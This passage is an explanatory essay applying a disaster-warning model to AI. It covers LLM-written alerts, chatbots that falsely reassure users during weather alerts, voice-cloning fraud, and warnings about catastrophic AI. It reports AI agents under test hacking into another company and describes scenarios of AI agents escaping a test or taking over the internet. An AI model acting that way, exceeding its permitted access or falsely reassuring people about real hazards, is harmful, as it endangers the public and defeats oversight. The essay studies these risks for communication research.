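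Two crisis communication experts then checked 1,000 of the messages. Five gave wrong advice and 38 needed small edits, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". If 0.5% of the full collection gave wrong advice, it would contain about 500 such messages, and a wrong instruction in a real alert can reach a whole county. The check also did not establish that the messages were complete. One of the paper's examples, about landslide risk in western Washington, names no issuing agency and gives no time by which to act.

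The most useful result for an emergency manager is that an LLM's instructions for an unfamiliar hazard were usually judged better when it had the official safety advice. Gonella and colleagues trained a smaller LLM on two of three hazards (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather) and had it write warnings for the third, with and without that advice. A second LLM, acting as judge, preferred the instructions written with the advice in 74% of comparisons for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes.

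Both versions described the danger about equally well, according to automatic measures of similarity to the reference messages, and the advice improved only the part about what to do. People need that part for protective action search, and Dana's alert lacked it. An agency that uses an LLM to draft warnings should therefore supply its own approved instructions rather than rely on what the LLM learned in training.

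Gonella and colleagues recommend using such systems to aid experts, not replace them. One reason to insist on this is that official government channels have posted AI misinformation during recent conflicts, sometimes deliberately and sometimes perhaps by accident, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025). The PADM suggests that the damage would outlast the post, because people's beliefs about a source's expertise and honesty affect how they respond to its next warning.

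### Do people trust a warning from an AI?

If an AI system issues the warning itself, those stakeholder perceptions apply to the AI. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI. When both sources gave the same message, trust and the intention to take protective action rose further.

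Anticipated regret became important when the sources conflicted. People thought about how they would feel if they chose wrongly, and this contributed to a tendency to follow the higher-level warning. The researchers explain their results with two pathways, one through trust and one through regret. The trust pathway corresponds closely to stakeholder perception, but regret has no obvious place among the PADM's three core perceptions. Based on the PADM, one would also expect people who receive conflicting warnings to look for more information before they choose.

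*Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 619 people in China. Warnings from experts, from an AI and from both together all affected disaster preparedness, but the combination had less effect than the two separate effects added together. The researchers attribute this to information fatigue. A simpler explanation is that a second warning with the same content adds little for people who already believe the first. The result is compatible with the other experiments, since two agreeing sources can have more effect than one without having twice the effect. The effect of the AI's warnings also varied considerably with people's education.

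The Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes survey research in the United States and Britain in which trust rose when organisations disclosed that AI had helped to write a crisis message, especially if they also mentioned human oversight. Agencies that use AI may still worry that admitting it will reduce trust in them.

All of this concerns people's first judgement of a source. It is probably more important for an agency to know how much people would still trust a source after an AI alert sent them to the wrong shelter.

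### Asking a chatbot whether the danger is real

People who receive a warning usually look for confirmation before they act, and many can now ask a chatbot. If Dana had asked one at 6:12, while the fire department's line was busy, a good answer could have saved her nearly twenty minutes, but a bad one could have led her to go back to cooking. After an earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast in 2025, the chatbot Grok wrongly told users that tsunami alerts had been cancelled, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

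*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how often LLMs give false reassurance about severe weather. The study began with an incident in Tucson, Arizona, where a version of a weather assistant without access to official alerts stated that there were none. The National Weather Service had issued two, and a flash flood warning was in force.

To see how common such answers were, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts from US cities over four days in October 2026 and replayed them to the assistant, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test included 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one. Fadurudeen ran the assistant with and without the alert data, and with either its normal instructions (the production prompt) or a neutral prompt. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard.

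| What the assistant had | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or greater alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and production prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3% |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 97% | 47% |
| No alerts, told to admit that it could not see them | 44.9% | 100% | 47% |

None of the replayed answers repeated the flat denial from Tucson. The assistant described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, which may be harder for a user to question. Telling it to admit that it could not see alerts did not reduce false reassurance. It made the admission in only 12 of 69 cases and gave false reassurance in 31. That raised the rate of false reassurance from 37.7% to 44.9%, an increase that could be due to chance.

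False reassurance gives people the wrong answer to the PADM's risk identification question, which is whether a threat exists. People already tend to assume at this stage that things are normal, and someone who accepts the reassurance has no reason to go on to the model's later questions.

Access to the alerts removed false reassurance, but with the neutral prompt the assistant still raised some alarm on 28 of the 32 quiet days (87.5%). It rated 27 of those alarms as minor, so the problem is less serious than the rate suggests. Adding one sentence that told the assistant to state plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency cut the rate to 31%. Something else in the production prompt must also help, because removing that sentence from it raised the rate only from 0% to 3%.

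Nobody acted on these answers, so the study cannot show whether needless alarms would make users ignore the assistant. For tornado warnings, the evidence on this is mixed.

There is reason for some caution about the zeros in the first row. Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person to label its answers. The rate of false reassurance under the production prompt was 9.1% in a first round of labelling, and fell to zero after Fadurudeen wrote more detailed categories and applied them to every answer. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so the study probably missed many short-lived warnings, and the sample contains no alert of the highest severity. The difference between having alerts and not having them is large enough that most of these problems would not erase it, but the exact percentages may not hold for tornadoes, hurricanes or other chatbots.

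The assistant also receives only an outline of each alert, such as the event, severity, area and headline, without the Weather Service's instructions on what to do. It can therefore confirm that a threat is real, but the LLM has to come up with its own advice when a user asks which action is best. The study did not assess whether that advice was right. After a chemical release, when the choice between leaving and staying indoors matters so much, an assistant built this way could answer Dana's first question correctly but get the fourth wrong.

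Fadurudeen recommends that assistants tell users whether they found no alert or did not check for one. They should also check whether an alert is only a test. An early version of the data contained ten tsunami warnings, all of them tests that the system had mistaken for real alerts.

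## What does the model imply for warnings about dangers from AI?

Two web searches found no studies that apply the PADM to AI risk, deepfakes or AI-enabled fraud. Such a study may still exist, but for now most of what one can say about how the model applies to these dangers is inference. The closest work, *Memahami Motivasi Perlindungan Pelajar terhadap E-mel Pancingan Data Janaan AI* by Tahir and Abdul Khir, uses a related theory to propose a protection motivation framework for how students respond to phishing emails written by AI.

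The model fits some dangers from AI better than others. If AI causes a power cut, people need the same precautions as in any other power cut. If a criminal clones a relative's voice, the victim has a specific defence. A warning that future AI could be catastrophic is much harder to fit into the model, because a household can do so little in response.

### A power cut caused by AI

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

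A household without water has the same needs whether a storm or a group of AI agents stopped the pumps. Lindell and Perry list the supplies that officials recommend for earthquakes: a battery radio, at least four gallons of water, a first-aid kit and four days of canned or dried food. All of these would also help after a cyberattack. In the PADM, people are more likely to take a precaution that is also useful for other purposes, so an emergency manager could promote this kit even if people disagree about the dangers of AI.

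Officials could also repeat mistakes from warnings about other hazards. Lindell and Perry note that water advisories often tell people to boil their drinking water, but don't explain whether that includes water for ice, brushing teeth or washing dishes. The advisories also often fail to mention that people could use bottled water or chlorine instead.

The cause does matter for communication. An attack on the internet could cut off phone alerts, news sites and chatbots at once, leaving people with sirens, battery radios, loudspeaker vans and their neighbours. Attackers might also send false messages, giving people a reason to doubt real ones. An alert for Dana's town might therefore read: "Harlow County Emergency Management. A cyberattack has stopped water treatment west of the river. Use only bottled water for drinking, cooking, ice and teeth, starting now. Ignore texts that say the water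 is safe. We will give the all-clear on local radio, not before noon on Thursday. Water east of the river is safe." The alert doesn't mention AI's involvement, which Dana doesn't need to know about to protect her family that evening.

Lindell and Perry advise communities to train a crisis communications team and set up procedures before an emergency, because improvised efforts can fail spectacularly. By contrast, Curi reports that the AI companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

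Under California's SB 53, AI incident reports go to the state's emergency office. These reports could give officials the facts they need for a warning, but households would benefit only if someone turned those facts into instructions and sent them out in time.

### Voice-cloning fraud

A criminal can clone someone's voice from a few seconds of audio on social media and use it to phone their family. The caller typically claims to be injured or under arrest and to need money immediately, according to *AI-powered scams*, a notice to residents from the City of Roseville, California.

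In the model's terms, the call is a false warning that has the features of an effective one. The caller appears to be someone the victim trusts, describes a specific threat to someone they love, tells them what to do and gives a deadline. Because the criminal impersonates a credible relative, the victim may act without asking further questions.

PYMNTS's *Attack Vectors 2024* explains that the defence is to call the supposed victim or someone close to them. This checking is a form of milling, which delays people from protecting themselves after a chemical leak but protects them here. If Dana hears Leo's voice begging for money, she should hang up and call his phone or his coach.

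The action costs almost nothing and takes little skill, and Dana can easily see why it works. But she has to learn it beforehand, because the caller will try to keep her from stopping to think. A campaign against voice cloning is therefore a hazard awareness programme, and people can put off the preparation as they do with strapping down a bookcase. Advice that needs no preparation, such as "hang up and call back", may suit people better than advice to agree on a family password, but researchers would have to test this.

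### Warnings that future AI could be catastrophic

A prominent warning of this kind came in September 2026 from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to help develop the next generation of AI faster. The other was that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

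Dana confirmed the ammonia leak by opening her back door and smelling it, but she has no comparable way to check a danger from AI. The Hugging Face incident was real, but nearly everyone learned of it from the news, and the news report was another message whose source they had to judge.

The social cues are mixed. Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, describes two resignations in the week before the essay appeared, including that of Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". This is a little like seeing the neighbours pack their cars. But the companies are still building AI, which an outsider could reasonably take as a sign that the danger is small. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety staff, explained it differently. He said many safety researchers feel that their companies are trapped in a race,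 and that if they stop, less careful people will take their place.

Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave much higher estimates than most. AI has advanced a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

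The people who know most about the danger from AI are also creating it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026). In the PADM, beliefs about a source's expertise and trustworthiness are separate, so someone can accept that Amodei understands AI and still suspect a commercial motive. Choe notes that some critics dismiss such warnings as a way to create excitement about AI, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

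Distrust of developers was common before this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. It found that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

Chemical companies have the same double role when they warn about their own plants. But a fire department can measure a gas leak for itself, while outsiders depend on AI companies for much of what they know about unreleased models. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside the companies could help, if the evaluators are free to tell the public what they find.

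### Amodei's warning as a warning message

The table compares the core of Amodei's warning (the passage about a takeover of the internet and the plan to prevent it) with the five parts of a complete warning.

| Part | Amodei's warning | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The chief executive of an AI company | Clear, but he has an interest in the matter |
| Hazard | AI agents take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Explains the mechanism, but gives the harm in dollars and not in effects on a household |
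| Location | The entire internet | Clear, but does not separate people at risk from people who are safe |
| Time | Such an attack could become possible in 6–12 months | Says when the danger might begin, but not when people must act |
| Guidance | Independent evaluators in AI companies, common standards among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments | Specific for companies and governments, but not for households |

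Amodei was proposing a policy, so it would be unfair to call this a bad emergency alert. He gave the companies and governments he addressed much more usable guidance than Dana received, and within hours Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, committed to independent evaluators. A company can take that step alone, while the others require help from competitors, the US government or foreign rivals. This fits the PADM's prediction that people prefer actions that need less cooperation, though it is one example and a commitment is only a first step.

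Two days after the essay appeared, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also called the risks overblown. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, sided with Amodei.

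Trump's posts contradict the warning at two points in the model. People first ask whether the threat is real, and Trump says it isn't. He also says that protecting them is the president's job, which resembles the belief that researchers once blamed for low rates of earthquake preparation. Without a deadline, few people are likely to look for information that would settle the conflict. Many will probably side with whichever source they already trusted, since they can't check the claim themselves.

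### Testing messages about AI risk

Two studies have measured how people respond to messages about AI risk, though neither used the PADM. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster). Each respondent completed 15 rounds, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages each time.

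Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. A similar explanation follows from the PADM, since losing a job is a personal consequence that people can picture, and work and children remind them of the danger every day.

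Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and they identify the groups that would be easiest to reach. That aim doesn't make their ranking wrong, but their method shows only which messages people prefer to others. It can't show whether any of the messages, including the lowest-ranked, would get people to sign a petition. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's result, as happened with mental health. The summary's claim that existential risk came last in every demographic group is overstated, since it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

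Warnings about everyday harms may also fail to build support for measures that would prevent a catastrophe. A person who fears for their job may support retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would keep an AI system under human control. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public pressure over everyday harms would make AI a bigger political issue and create conditions for regulating its risks more generally, but their survey did not test this.

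The other study took place at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

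Respondents' average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study also had no comparison group and measured opinions immediately after the event, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%, so it had little room to grow.

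These results are compatible with those of the message test. Someone may come to think a danger is more likely after an hour of argument, yet still find little reason to contact a politician in a short message about it. In the model, believing in a threat is only the first decision stage, and the Harvard survey did not measure what people intended to do.

### Would a smaller disaster act as a cue?

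People who work on AI safety sometimes hope for or expect a "warning shot", an AI disaster small enough to recover from but serious enough to make people act. Many AI industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

The PADM gives some support to this idea. Recent, frequent or severe experience of a hazard makes people expect more harm from it and think about it more often. The experience can also be indirect, through harm to relatives, friends, neighbours or colleagues. A blackout in Dana's own street would therefore probably affect her more than an attack on a company she had never heard of.

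AI provides some evidence as well. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous expert warnings, then rose in August 2025 when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post about the debate over slowing AI, thezvi writes that many people became far more alarmed after the Hugging Face incident. One of them was Amodei, who in 2023 had thought that a slowdown made little sense. The incident was one of two things that changed his mind.

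But the same incident shows how a warning shot can fail. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, which, as Amodei says, makes it easy to dismiss. Trump's "hoax" posts came two months later. People also disagreed about what the incident meant. Choe reports that some saw an AI going "rogue", while researchers said this description might humanise a system pursuing a goal people had set. Similarly, people can clearly see the sea draw back before a tsunami and still misunderstand it.

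A larger attack might be just as hard to interpret. Curi expects a fight over blame whether AI agents escape from a test or a criminal misuses a public model. In a recent attack on South Korean financial organisations, a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. People could disagree about whether this is evidence that AI is dangerous or an ordinary crime that calls for better bank security.

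Even if everyone blamed AI, they would still have to agree on what to do. The planners Curi describes assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly. But people can already download many capable models and run them themselves, and experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system. A disaster is likely to make the public want action, but they will still have to work out which action is right. That is a strong reason to develop and debate the options beforehand, and it explains why the companies are keen to reach Congress first.

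One encouraging case is the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the effects of nuclear war and influenced opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute its success partly to the fact that people already knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this view, a fictional or future danger is easier to take seriously after a real disaster of a similar kind, and today's warnings about AI have no such disaster to refer to.

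### Political remedies and disputed dangers

The PADM describes how households protect themselves, but most proposed remedies for catastrophic AI risk are political. Dana can't protect herself from a badly controlled AI system by sealing her windows, as she can with ammonia.

The model's treatment of hazard adjustments partly answers this objection. Lindell and Perry already apply the model to long-term actions that require cooperation from others, and researchers could describe political actions in the same way. They could ask Dana how much time she thinks it takes to write to a representative, how many other people would have to join in, and whether writing would reduce the risk. The answers might show that people who already accept the danger see no point in writing, in which case a more frightening message would not help.

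The answer is only partial because bolting a house to its foundation protects that house, whereas a law protects everyone, including people who did nothing to get it passed. So Dana could believe that regulation works and still leave the campaigning to others. Her decision may depend heavily on what she thinks her friends expect of her. In 2012, Lindell and Perry wrote that no PADM research had explicitly examined this kind of social expectation as attitude researchers define it.

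The other difficulty is deciding what counts as success. In Dana's gas leak, the fire chief knows that people should stay indoors, so a warning succeeds if they stay there. With catastrophic AI risk, experts dispute both the size of the danger and the remedy. A campaign could persuade millions of people to support a policy that turned out to be useless or harmful. Changes in belief are hard to judge for the same reason. The rise of six percentage points at Harvard was an improvement only if the audience's earlier estimates were too low, which the survey can't establish.

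Lindell and Perry's advice on new technologies suggests that it is better to find out how people think about AI before measuring their reactions to it. Their own example is nanotechnology. In one method, researchers interview people at length about their beliefs and how those beliefs fit together, then combine the answers into a shared picture. In another, they ask a small group very broad questions and use the common themes to write a questionnaire that includes both accurate and mistaken beliefs.

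For AI, researchers could mark some of these beliefs true or false, such as beliefs about whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked a company without instructions to do so. They could not mark estimates of the probability of extinction in the same way. A fair test of a message about catastrophic AI would therefore check whether people understood the established facts, knew where experts disagreed and could describe the main proposals, whatever they then decided to support.
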